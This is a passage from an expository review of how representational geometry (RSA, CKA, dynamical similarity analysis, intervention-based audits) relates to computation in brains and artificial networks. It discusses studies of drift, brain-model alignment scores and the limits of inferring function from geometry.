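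The best-supported result is that the geometry changed during the session. For each stimulus, Raju took the two earliest and two latest repetitions and divided them in two ways. In the blocked version, one RDM came from the early trials and the other from the late ones. In the interleaved version, each RDM came from one early and one late trial per stimulus. If the geometry had stayed the same, the two RDMs should have agreed equally well, on average, in both versions. Agreement was 0.027 higher in the interleaved version, which is large relative to the overall average of 0.04.

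A second test divided each session into four successive blocks. In all ten mice, RDMs tended to be less similar when the blocks were further apart, which gave the smallest possible one-sided p-value, 1/1,024. Raju does not claim to know the cause, which could be learning, tiredness or a slight movement of the electrodes. An experimenter who pools all the trials in a session may therefore be averaging over several geometries.

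### When neurons change and behaviour does not

Neuroscientists call it *representational drift* when neurons' responses to something familiar change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) cites reports of drift in the hippocampus and several areas of the cortex, including those for vision, hearing and smell. Drift is puzzling because later stages of the brain can still produce constant behaviour from the changing responses.

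Part of the answer may be that the neurons change together in a way that preserves the geometry, as a rotation does. The next stage must also adjust to the new axes, even though the distances stay the same. In the toy network with four pictures, the last step classified a picture as an animal when feature 2 was positive. The rotation moves the dog from 3 to −1.4 on that feature, so without an adjustment the network classifies the dog as a vehicle.

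Si and Qin studied drift in artificial networks, where they could control the learning rule. They trained image classifiers on 20 successive tasks, each with five new classes, and after every stage of training recorded the responses to the same images from the first task. Simple sequential training made the networks forget earlier tasks. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, kept the representations almost still, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. *Experience replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, worked best. Networks trained with replay still performed well on the first task, although their activations for the same images drifted steadily.

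The relations among the images changed much less than the activations. In the three later stages of these networks, the CKA between successive checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and after 19 further tasks it was still about 0.68 to 0.80. Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift roughly preserves the geometry. This is plausible, but CKA mainly reflects the directions with the most variance, so a stable arrangement of the classes could hide changes among the images within each class. They also used ordinary rather than debiased CKA, so a shuffled control is needed to show how much of the remaining similarity is real.

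Recurrent networks, whose activity unfolds over time, showed a similar pattern. With replay, they learned 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition and kept their accuracy at 95% or more in almost every case. Between the two most distant checkpoints, the average activity of the units in a trial correlated at about 0.63, but the time courses of individual units correlated at only 0.43.

Si and Qin then combined replay with a penalty that held the first task's representation in place. Accuracy on the first task hardly changed, but stronger penalties made the networks worse at learning new tasks. An auditor should therefore not treat drift as forgetting, and a developer who suppresses drift may make later learning worse. The experiment doesn't show that drift itself helps learning, because the penalty may have restricted the networks in other ways. It also doesn't show that brains drift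 because of replay.

### Predicting neurons from a network, and a network from neurons

Neuroscientists also use artificial networks as models of the brain. To test a model, they show the same images to the network and an animal. They use some of the images to fit a regression from the network's features to each neuron's responses, then measure how well it predicts the responses to the rest.

*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) applies this method to recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The data cover 3,200 images, with each site's response averaged over 50 presentations. The score corrects for noise, much as a noise ceiling does. If a site's predicted and actual responses correlate at 0.6 and its reliability is 0.81, the correlation is divided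 by √0.81 = 0.9 and then squared, which gives 44% of the explainable variance.

A regression that predicts brain responses from a network's features uses the features that help and gives the others no weight. If a brain area only distinguished animals from vehicles, a network with a feature for that distinction would predict the area's responses perfectly, whether it had one extra feature, such as size, or nine. This helps to explain why very different networks can get similar scores, as Conwell and colleagues have reported for models of the human visual cortex.

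Reverse prediction uses regression to predict the network's units from the neurons. In the example, the brain area predicts one of the first network's two features and one of the second network's ten, so the average scores are 50% and 10%. Muzellec and Kar introduced this test in 2026 and, according to Kostousov and colleagues, found that networks predict neurons much better than neurons predict networks.

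The two scores can be combined in a bidirectional index:

index = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. It is 67% for the first network in the example and 18% for the second, although both have a perfect forward score.

The reverse score could be low even if the brain has the network's other features, because 168 sites are a tiny sample of the neurons in the area and may not include the ones that carry those features. One way to check would be to predict one monkey's neurons from the same number of sites in another monkey. If that score were also low, the small sample could be the cause.

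### Raising the score by changing the geometry

Kostousov and colleagues tested whether changing a network's geometry would improve the bidirectional index. They trained image networks, without neural data, to match two altered versions of the same picture. They added a penalty to control how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next. If the variance of component *i* is proportional to *i*^−α, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance when α is 1, and about a thirtieth when α is 1.5. A higher α concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

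In the networks with the highest α, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%, and the index rose from about 20% to 31%, a relative improvement of 55%. The accompanying loss in forward prediction appears large, although the paper describes it as modest. The reported reverse scores and indices imply that the forward score fell from about 60% to about 33%. Because the published numbers are rounded, the forward score could have started as low as 44%, but the loss would still be substantial.

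The choice of index therefore matters, because on these estimates the simple average of the two scores falls from 36% to 31% while the harmonic mean rises. A network can also improve its reverse score by losing features. If the second network in the example dropped its nine extra features, its reverse score would rise from 10% to 100% without predicting the brain any better. Something similar may have happened here, since the networks with higher α had fewer effective dimensions and predicted the neurons less well.

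The improvement also didn't come from matching the brain's pattern of variance. Earlier measurements in visual cortex found α to be about 1, but the alignment score kept rising in networks with α between 1.2 and 1.6, even as α moved further from the cortical value.

Kostousov and colleagues do not claim that α is the only cause. The forward score depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the value of α, so the penalty must have changed something else too. They also tested only one layer of one type of network on one set of recordings. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can raise a forward score considerably without using any neural data.

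### Are the axes of a brain's geometry arbitrary?

RSA and CKA generally ignore rotations, which is reasonable if it doesn't matter which neuron carries which signal. But if evolution or learning favours particular axes, these measures miss something that brains share.

One way to test whether neurons' axes are arbitrary is to pair each neuron in one individual with its best match in another, using each neuron only once. The toy network shows that this test detects rotation, because the average correlation between matched features is 1 when the network is paired with an exact copy of itself but only 0.78 when it is paired with its rotated version. If real neurons match much better before a random rotation than after it, their axes are not arbitrary.

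Khosla and colleagues (2024) developed measures that are sensitive to the axes. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), they found that both brains and artificial networks have privileged axes, and that these converge across systems. This is a good reason to report a one-to-one match alongside RSA or CKA when comparing a model with a brain. Feature-split stability can also be informative about a population of neurons whose axes have a function, though it would be arbitrary if the axes were, because it depends on them. In an artificial example with 64 features, Raju found that a rotation lowered feature-split stability from 0.90 to about zero while CKA stayed at 1.

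Privileged axes could persist despite drift if neurons exchanged roles over time while the set of roles stayed the same. One-to-one matching would then still pair every neuron, whereas a general rotation of the population would lower the matching score. Recordings of the same neurons over several weeks could distinguish the two kinds of drift.

### Do the scores reveal a shared mechanism?

Networks trained only on images can predict neural activity, which is some evidence that they share a mechanism with brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that brains and machines face the same problem of efficiently extracting the underlying structure of images, text and sounds. Many networks also learn tasks that the visual system evolved to perform, such as recognising objects. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* reports a finding by Hosseini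 and colleagues (2024) that the more a network's representations agree with those of other networks, the better they align with the brain. If many systems arrive at the same solution, the problem may have few good solutions.

Two systems can form similar representations of the same pictures through different computations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites evidence that training data strongly affects alignment with the brain, and a proposal by Antonello and Huth that general-purpose representations align well whatever task produced them. Either could explain the alignment between networks and brains even if they share no mechanism. A representation can also give some features far more variance than their role in the computation justifies, which affects alignment scores.

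A simulation by Raju compared three ways a circuit could stabilise its responses when 75% of its input is missing. Recurrent connections made the geometry more repeatable than a simple feedforward filter did, but not significantly more than divisive normalisation, in which the population's overall activity scales down each response. The comparison included only ten of the 20 simulated networks, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, finding a repeatable geometry in a real brain area would not show that the area uses recurrence.

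Brain-model scores are therefore more useful for rejecting models than for confirming them. If one monkey's recordings predict another's neurons far better than a network does, the network lacks something that the two monkeys share. If the network does as well as the other monkey, both when its units predict neurons and when neurons predict its units, and its units match single neurons, many simpler explanations for a high score become less likely. To show that the network and the brain compute the same way, researchers would still have to intervene in both, for example by silencing matched groups of units and neurons and checking whether the same errors follow.

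## Can two systems share a geometry and compute different things?

Researchers have built systems that share a geometry but compute different things, and systems that compute the same thing with very different geometries. Most geometric audits, however, depend on inferring similar processing from similar geometry. For example, an audit might conclude that a network and a brain area process pictures in the same way because they arrange the same pictures in the same way. It is less clear how often geometry and computation differ like this in systems that nobody designed to show it.

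The inference rests on one or more of these assumptions:

- A signal with a lot of variance in a representation matters a lot to the computation.
- Systems with similar geometry perform similar computations.
- A change in geometry means a change in behaviour.

Neuroscientists have some grounds for linking geometry with computation. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) reviews model networks and relates the geometry of their activity to three classes of computation. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes timing in the brain as paths of neural activity "whose geometry reflects the required computation". But both papers explain the geometry starting from a known task. An auditor often wants to infer an unknown computation from the geometry, which is harder because several computations may fit the same geometry.

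### Does more variance mean more importance?

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to answer two separate, equally important yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a one, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were noise.

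The trained network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the answers they could predict from each feature (a property of the input, not a column of the representation). The easy feature accounted for over 50% and the hard one for only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an essay on what these experiments mean for neuroscience.

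Both signals caused the network's answers. Adding a vector along the easy feature's direction could flip every easy answer without changing the hard ones. Adding one along the hard feature's direction could flip every hard answer without changing the easy ones, unless the vector was extremely long. Flipping the hard answers took a shorter vector, as the hard feature's lower variance would suggest. If a feature is present half the time, its variance grows with the square of the distance between the two groups of points, so ten times the variance means the groups are about 3.2 times as far apart.

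An auditor who plotted the first two principal components would see two separate clusters, sorted by the easy feature, and might conclude that the network computes only that feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless they kept at least four components.

Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem, because it would also amplify directions that do not affect the outputs. The network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in this layer can affect them. In the last layer, an auditor can find these directions from the output weights, but this method is not available for a brain recording.

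### Why the hard feature gets less variance

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance devoted to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap in variance between the two features narrowed but did not disappear.

The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. Network C has one unit for "at least one" (OR) and one for "both" (AND), and subtracts the second from the first. Network D has one unit for "X only" and one for "Y only", and adds them.

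| X, Y | C: OR | C: AND | D: X only | D: Y only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network C maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, so its representation doesn't record which input was on. Network D maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, so its representation doesn't record whether both inputs were on or both were off. No function can convert one representation into the other, because each discards a distinction that the other preserves. The value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either network, although neither computes anything else. By contrast, when a unit copies an easy feature, that feature explains all of the unit's variance.

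To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression using all 16 patterns of the four relevant entries instead of only the hard answer. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared or, in some cases, reversed slightly.

Other details of training also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features that appeared in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones that appeared in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally explained more variance.

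An auditor can't correct for these effects with a simple rule. Easy features usually dominated, but networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) and the Adam optimizer slightly favoured hard features. Residual networks trained on pictures of single objects strongly favoured shape, although they learned colour more easily.

Variance is a poor guide to what the original network uses, but it did predict what a new classifier would learn from these representations. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

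### Similar geometry and different computations

Networks C and D always give the same answer, but the rank correlation between their RDMs is −1, the lowest possible value. In network C, the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the smallest, and the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the largest. In network D, these two are reversed. The other four distances are equal to one another within each network.

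Trained networks show a milder version of this. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different combinations of features, with five networks per combination. Networks trained on several hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature was very similar under RSA to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

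This is a problem for the usual reference value, the similarity between copies of a network with different random starting points. Copies that compute hard features may be less similar to each other than to a network that can't compute those features. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same concern about noise ceilings based on comparisons between individual brains.

Whether networks C and D compute differently depends on what "computation" means. A defender of RSA could say that they do, because their intermediate steps differ. But the 2024 experiments define computation as the mapping from inputs to outputs, and by that definition they compute the same thing. The high similarity between the two-feature network and the easy-only networks is also partly correct, since both compute the easy feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neither computes anything else.

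The choice of inputs can also make unrelated systems look alike. Suppose one system responds only to shape and another only to texture. If every animal in the test is round and furry, and every vehicle is angular and smooth, the two RDMs are identical. If we instead test one picture of each of the four combinations of shape and texture, the correlation between the RDMs falls from 1 to −0.5. With many pictures of each combination, it approaches zero.

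*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with two simulated systems. The similarity of two inputs depended on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them in the other. The two geometries were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, in which distance and angle varied together, but not for a set of dogs and aeroplanes. The researchers call the false agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

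They extended the argument to real neural data and argued that such confounds are likely in common datasets because the categories form a hierarchy. Dogs and cats share fur, legs and eyes, so almost any of these properties would separate them from cars. The shuffled controls used in brain comparisons don't remove this problem, because shuffling breaks the match between the two systems' inputs, which removes false agreement along with any real agreement.

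Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, reaches the related philosophical conclusion that RSA cannot establish that a network works the way the brain does. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that two systems can support similar decoding because of small, unrepresentative groups of units. Standard alignment scores can then miss fundamental differences in how their whole populations are organised.

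### The same path with different dynamics

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so much of its computation lies in how one state leads to the next. Suppose three systems each keep a running total. At every step, a system multiplies its total by a fixed number and adds an input. The number is 0.9 in a leaky system, 1 in a perfect one and 1.1 in an unstable one. We can choose inputs for each system that make all three totals follow the path 0, 1, 2, 3.

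| Multiplier | Inputs that produce the path | Effect of a disturbance of 1 after ten steps | Variance between trials after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.59 | 27.3 |

The last column assumes random noise with a variance of 1 at every step. The average paths are identical, so any measure that compares only those paths can't distinguish the systems. But a disturbance decays in the leaky system, persists in the perfect one and grows in the unstable one.

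Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, used a more elaborate version of this problem, with three kinds of noisy network that accumulate evidence for a decision. They had tuned the inputs so that the average trajectories matched. Their method, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), combines each state with several earlier ones and fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. It then finds the rotation C that brings the two systems' matrices closest together:

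distance = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

DSA could separate the three kinds of network because it used individual noisy trials as well as the averages. In the running-total example, the matrices would be the numbers 0.9, 1 and 1.1.

The same study tested the opposite case with 240 recurrent networks, which had to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Their designs varied, but all used eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each combination of pulses. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by design, as if they worked differently, while the DSA distances between them were close to zero.

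Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that DSA is not a reliable test either. On their definition, two systems perform the same computation if we can relabel the states of one so that it follows the rules of the other, a relationship called conjugacy. If f and g are the update rules and h is the relabelling, the condition is

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

For example, one system doubles a positive number at every step, and another adds 1. The first goes through 1, 2, 4, 8 and the second through 0, 1, 2, 3. Taking the base-2 logarithm turns the first sequence into the second, so the systems are conjugate. Their geometries differ because the distance between successive numbers grows in the first system and stays the same in the second.

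DSA allows only rotations of the fitted matrices, but a valid relabelling may not correspond to a rotation, and a rotation may not correspond to any relabelling. Two systems may therefore have a small DSA distance and compute different things, or a large one and compute the same thing. Godara and colleagues propose searching over possible relabellings instead. This worked better than DSA in their tests, but they always included the correct relabelling in the family they searched, and nobody knows which family would contain it for a brain.

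The three running totals matched only because their inputs differed, so a comparison also has to account for inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a method that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs before comparing them.

### Can geometry capture dynamics after all?

Some of these failures come from measuring too little of the geometry. In the running-total example, the three systems have the same average path but very different scatter around it. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* (2024) shows that including scatter in the measures can help distinguish noisy dynamics, even though these measures don't explicitly account for time.

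Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, go further and follow the geometry from moment to moment. They measure how far a network's state moves when one of its inputs changes slightly. If the state is x and the input is u, this sensitivity is

G = ‖∂x/∂u‖²

With several inputs, G becomes a matrix that also records whether the inputs move the state in similar directions.

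In one task, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered. At the end, it had to report whether that signal was positive or negative. The network was about equally sensitive to both signals at first. By the time of the answer, it had compressed differences due to the irrelevant signal and stretched differences near the boundary between the two answers. A measurement at the start would not have shown which signal the network would use.

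In a memory task, the network had to store two angles and report them in order after a delay. Its states formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which each point is defined by two angles. While the network reported one angle, it compressed the torus along the direction of the other.

These results are a good reason not to give up on geometry in recurrent networks. However, Pellegrino and Chadwick knew the task, the relevant inputs and the network's equations, which an auditor may not know. They also acknowledge that different networks can produce the same geometry, and leave open whether those networks might compute differently.

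### The same outputs from almost any geometry

A system's geometry can change while its behavior stays the same, so an auditor who infers a change in behavior from a change in geometry may be wrong. Suppose that, in the toy network from the first section, we multiply feature 1 by ten for every picture and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The next layer receives exactly the same input, so no answer can change. But the cosine distance between the dog (now 40, 3) and the car (now 40, −3) falls from 0.72 to 0.01.

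Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The output stays the same, but the hidden geometry changes unless Q is a rotation. The hidden layer can also carry irrelevant information about the input, as long as the second layer cancels it. In one example, the researchers gave a network a solution that was optimal for a classification task and arranged the hidden points in the outline of an elephant.

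They then changed networks' weights at random while keeping the outputs on the training data identical. When the hidden geometry was free to vary, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the networks performed the same task or different ones. A readout trained on the initial representation soon failed because it stayed fixed while the second layer adjusted to the changes. Representational drift in brains could therefore preserve behaviour even if it changed the geometry.

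The researchers also altered a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images to look like two elephants, while requiring its predicted labels to stay the same on the whole training set. The altered network might still behave differently on new images. However, rescaling units or adding units with no outgoing connections preserves every output exactly, and the researchers used such changes to produce a geometry unrelated to the task. Davari and colleagues had already shown something similar for CKA.

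Conversely, a change in a later layer can alter the outputs while the audited layer stays the same. Harmless fine-tuning may disrupt refusals in this way.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The following example simplifies a scheme by van Dijk and colleagues (2010).

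An encryption scheme can use a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the sender adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. To decrypt the result, the receiver divides it by 101 and reads an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. For example, 712 is 7 × 101 + 5, and 5 is odd, so 712 stands for 1.

| Encrypted number | Remainder | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|
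| 712 | 5 | 1 |
| 411 | 7 | 1 |
| 911 | 2 | 0 |
| 712 + 911 = 1,623 | 7 | 1 |
| 712 × 911 = 648,632 | 10 | 0 |
| 712 × 411 = 292,632 | 35 | 1 |

Adding two encrypted numbers computes the XOR of the hidden values, and multiplying them computes AND. With a constant 1, these two operations can build any logical function. The remainders grow with each operation but must stay below 101, so practical schemes use far larger numbers and need a way to control this growth.

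The computer performs the calculation correctly at every step, but distances between the encrypted numbers are useless to anyone without the secret number. The number 712 is closer to 911, which encrypts the opposite value, than to 411, which encrypts the same value. Encrypting the same value again would usually produce a different number, so an RDM would mostly reflect the random choices made during encryption.

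Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute with information that has no visible geometric structure, but that doesn't make such systems likely. Lampinen and colleagues note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and nothing obvious in ordinary training would lead a network to use it. A system that acts on the result has to decrypt it at some stage, and an auditor who can examine that stage may find the structure there.

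### Does ordinary training tie geometry to function?

The elephants exist because researchers looked for them. Ordinary training from small random weights gave the digit network a geometry that reflected the ten digits, and all 240 memory networks arrived at the same cube-like arrangement of stable states. These results support the view that extreme dissociations are rare in trained systems, but they don't help with the variance problem, which Lampinen and colleagues found in networks trained in standard ways.

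Noise may explain why trained networks don't use arbitrary geometries, but Braun, Grant and Saxe show that noise in the inputs is not enough to explain it. In a linear network, the extra error it causes depends only on the overall mapping W₂W₁, so the hidden geometry doesn't affect that error. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry either.

Noise in the weights constrains the hidden geometry. Under suitable scaling, the expected error rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. If both terms are 1 for some hidden unit, multiplying its activations by a and dividing its output weight by a leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the sum becomes a² + 1/a². This is 2 when a is 1 and about 100 when a is 10, so the network is much more sensitive to noise in its weights when a is 10. The solutions with the lowest expected error all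 have the same hidden geometry, apart from rotations.

Regularisation that favours small weights may have a similar effect, but minimising the size of the weights gives a different geometry from minimising the effect of weight noise, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different geometries if their training favoured different solutions. The exact results apply only to linear networks. In the digit networks, expanded versions lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals did, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it for larger models.

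Two networks can have the same hidden geometry and give different outputs, even when that geometry is uniquely determined. In the solutions that best resist weight noise, the hidden geometry depends on the target outputs only through the dot products between them. Suppose one network must give +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and another must do the reverse. The dot products are the same for both tasks, so the two networks have the same hidden geometry but give opposite answers to every picture.

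Separately trained systems often develop similar geometries, perhaps because a problem has few good solutions. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that the systems may have converged mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the comparison whether or not they are the most important.

### What identical geometry guarantees

Geometry does fix what a linear readout can recover. Let K be the Gram matrix, y a list of target values and λ a penalty on large weights. The best penalised linear readout gives the predictions

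K(K + λI)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix. The individual features don't appear in this formula, so two systems with the same Gram matrix support exactly the same predictions for any set of targets. Their representations differ at most by a rotation, apart from unused features. A nonlinear later stage could therefore also do the same work with either, once someone had adjusted its incoming weights.

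This does link geometry to function, and it applies to the two networks with opposite answers, since either hidden layer could support either task. But it only shows what a later stage could recover, not what the existing later stage uses, as with feature 1 of the toy network.

A high CKA score guarantees much less, because CKA hardly depends on directions with little variance. Suppose the network studied by Lampinen and colleagues had only two directions, with a variance of 50 for the easy feature and 5 for the hard one. Deleting the hard feature would remove one of the network's two abilities, but the CKA between the original and altered representations would still be 0.995.

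## What would make a geometric finding good evidence about function?

Each of the three assumptions that link geometry to function fails in some systems, so an investigator has to test the link in each case. A geometric finding is better evidence about function if simpler explanations can't account for it and if it predicts new results. The strongest evidence comes from changing the geometry and checking whether the system's behaviour changes more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere.

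### Ruling out simpler explanations

The choice of null determines which simpler explanations a result can exclude. Suppose a language model's representations separate rude messages from polite ones with a score of 0.30. When the auditor shuffles the labels freely, 95% of the shuffles score below 0.02, far less than 0.30. But the rude messages in the sample are also shorter. If the auditor shuffles labels only among messages of similar length, the link between rudeness and length remains, and 95% of the shuffles score below 0.28, so length could explain nearly all of the separation. In the search through 141 hypotheses about single-cell models, a null of this kind eliminated many results that had passed a less strict one.

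A partial correlation serves the same purpose when the simpler explanation is a measured quantity, such as class separation, accuracy, or effect size in the CRISPR screens, but it works only if that quantity is measured well. Suppose a geometric score and steering success are related only through class separation, which correlates at 0.8 with each. The score and steering success then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and controlling for separation reduces this to zero. If half the variance in the measured separation is noise, its correlation with each falls to 0.57, and the partial correlation is 0.47. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the geometry helps predict steering success beyond what separation predicts. Using several independent measures of separation as controls reduces this risk.

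The outcome used to test a geometric finding must also be measured independently of the geometry. In Raju's steering tests, the outcome was the accuracy of a probe that relied on the same embeddings as the geometric score. A better outcome would be ratings of the text a model writes after steering, given by people who haven't seen the activations.

A forecast is more convincing if the investigator fixes the measure and the threshold first, then applies them to systems that were not used to choose them. Those systems should come from different families, because a rule developed on some RegNets may work on other RegNets for reasons specific to that design. The forecast should also beat a simpler one, such as a forecast based on published accuracy.

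### Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

A finding can pass these tests and still depend on a choice that nobody had a strong reason to make, such as a learning rate or a random seed. Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024) measure this dependence in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*. They adapt multiverse analysis from psychology, where researchers repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices. They consider choices about a model's design, its training, and the selection and preparation of data.

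The PRESTO method passes the same dataset through every model and projects each resulting cloud of points onto a few dimensions. It then connects points at gradually increasing distances, as in Kendiukhov's search for loops, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in, a technique called persistent homology. PRESTO turns each record into a function called a persistence landscape and computes its overall size as a single number. It measures sensitivity to one choice as the square root of the average variance in this size when only that choice changes.

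For example, suppose two random seeds give landscape sizes of 10 and 12 with a low learning rate, and 20 and 22 with a high one. Changing only the seed gives the pairs (10, 12) and (20, 22), each with a variance of 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Changing only the learning rate gives (10, 20) and (12, 22), each with a variance of 25, so the sensitivity is 5. An investigator who trained every model with the low learning rate would miss the larger effect.

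Wayland and colleagues argue that if models with different settings perform equally well but have very different geometries, we can't use those geometries to understand the models. This is right for claims about how networks in general solve a task, but it goes too far for claims about one model, because that model's particular geometry may still be what produces its answers.

PRESTO also would not detect a change in which all the cats and all the cars exchanged places in the cloud, because the clusters and loops would stay the same. Its sensitivity score compares only the sizes of landscapes, so it shows no variation between different landscapes of equal size. An auditor can avoid both problems by recomputing the result of the audit for each reasonable distance measure, layer and set of inputs, then applying the same variance calculation to those results.

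### What geometry can support without an intervention

*A framework for auditing grounding claims* makes it optional to compare internal distances with distances between meanings, but for claims about accuracy it requires a declared readout and a declared target for each item. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which is evidence about how the vectors are organised but doesn't show that a system interprets any of these words correctly.

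The framework's worked example is an agent that moves around a 10 × 10 plane in response to commands such as RED WEST, which means one step west of the red landmark. When the researchers read out the agent's interpretations of single words, the largest error was 0.098, so adding two of these interpretations would give an error of at most 0.196, well within the success radius of 0.5. But the agent's interpretation of RED WEST, a combination missing from its training, was off by 0.580. The agent failed to combine the two words even though its arrangement of single words was accurate.

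The researchers also disabled the agent's processing of everything after the first word. Successful commands fell from seven out of eight to none, so this processing contributes to the agent's performance. Whether training retained the mechanism because of this contribution is a separate question under the framework, and the experiment doesn't answer it. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the processing matters, because the intervention removed all of it. Showing that a particular geometric structure matters requires a narrower intervention.

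### One geometric explanation, tested in full

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* tests explanations of systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "John loves Mary" should also understand "Mary loves John". The researchers audited versions of the language model T5 that they had trained to translate sentences into logical forms such as help(agent=freya, theme=kira). The data consist of 96 sets of seven matched items, most of which change one detail, such as who helps whom. The normally trained model made no errors on the 32 sets held out from training, even though six of them used a construction it had never seen.

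The protocol compares two explanations of this success. The *binding* explanation is that the model holds a signal for which name fills which role. The *geometry* explanation is that the relevant information lies in relations spread across the network. To test it, the researchers intervened on three classes of object:

- interaction objects, which are subspaces of a layer that encode the relation between the names, given the verb
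- cross-step bridges, which carry the relation from one step of writing the output to another
- query–source relations, which connect a step of the output to the relevant name in the input

The researchers used three kinds of intervention. Interchange copies a signal from one sentence to its matched partner, necessity tests remove or weaken the signal, and repair copies it from an easy sentence into a hard one with the same meaning. They compared the effect of each intervention with that of the strongest matched control, such as copying the signal for the wrong role.

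One matched set illustrates the scoring for the binding explanation. Interchange had an effect of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control, so its advantage was 0.331. The protocol converts this into a support score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.331 − 0.245)/0.05)) = 0.85

Here 0.245 is the boundary that separated used from unused signals in control models, and an advantage exactly at that boundary would score 0.5. Necessity and repair also scored higher than their controls. The set then had to pass several checks. At least 60% of the altered states had to look natural, and 71% did. At least half of the effects had to occur on the items that the explanation predicted, and 57% did. The verdict was "Causal-use".

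The researchers applied the same approach to the geometry explanation in seven separate T5 models, some of which they had deliberately weakened.

| Verdict | What it requires | Geometry runs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-use | The signal is recoverable, interventions on it beat the controls, and the gates pass | 2 (both fully trained models) |
| Present-only | The signal is recoverable, but the evidence from interventions is insufficient | 1 (an intermediate training condition) |
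| Unsupported | The evidence that the signal is present is weak, unstable or not linked to the right items | 3 (a weak model, another intermediate condition and a model with a strongly masked readout) |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, two verdicts score too closely, or the gates fail or conflict | 1 (a model with a moderately masked readout) |

The two "Causal-use" verdicts don't show which structure caused the changes in what the models wrote. In a separate variant, the researchers weakened one subspace in the connection between the input and the output. All six runs received "Causal-use", but only because interchange had a strong effect. Removing the subspace did no more damage than the strongest control, and repair provided no evidence.

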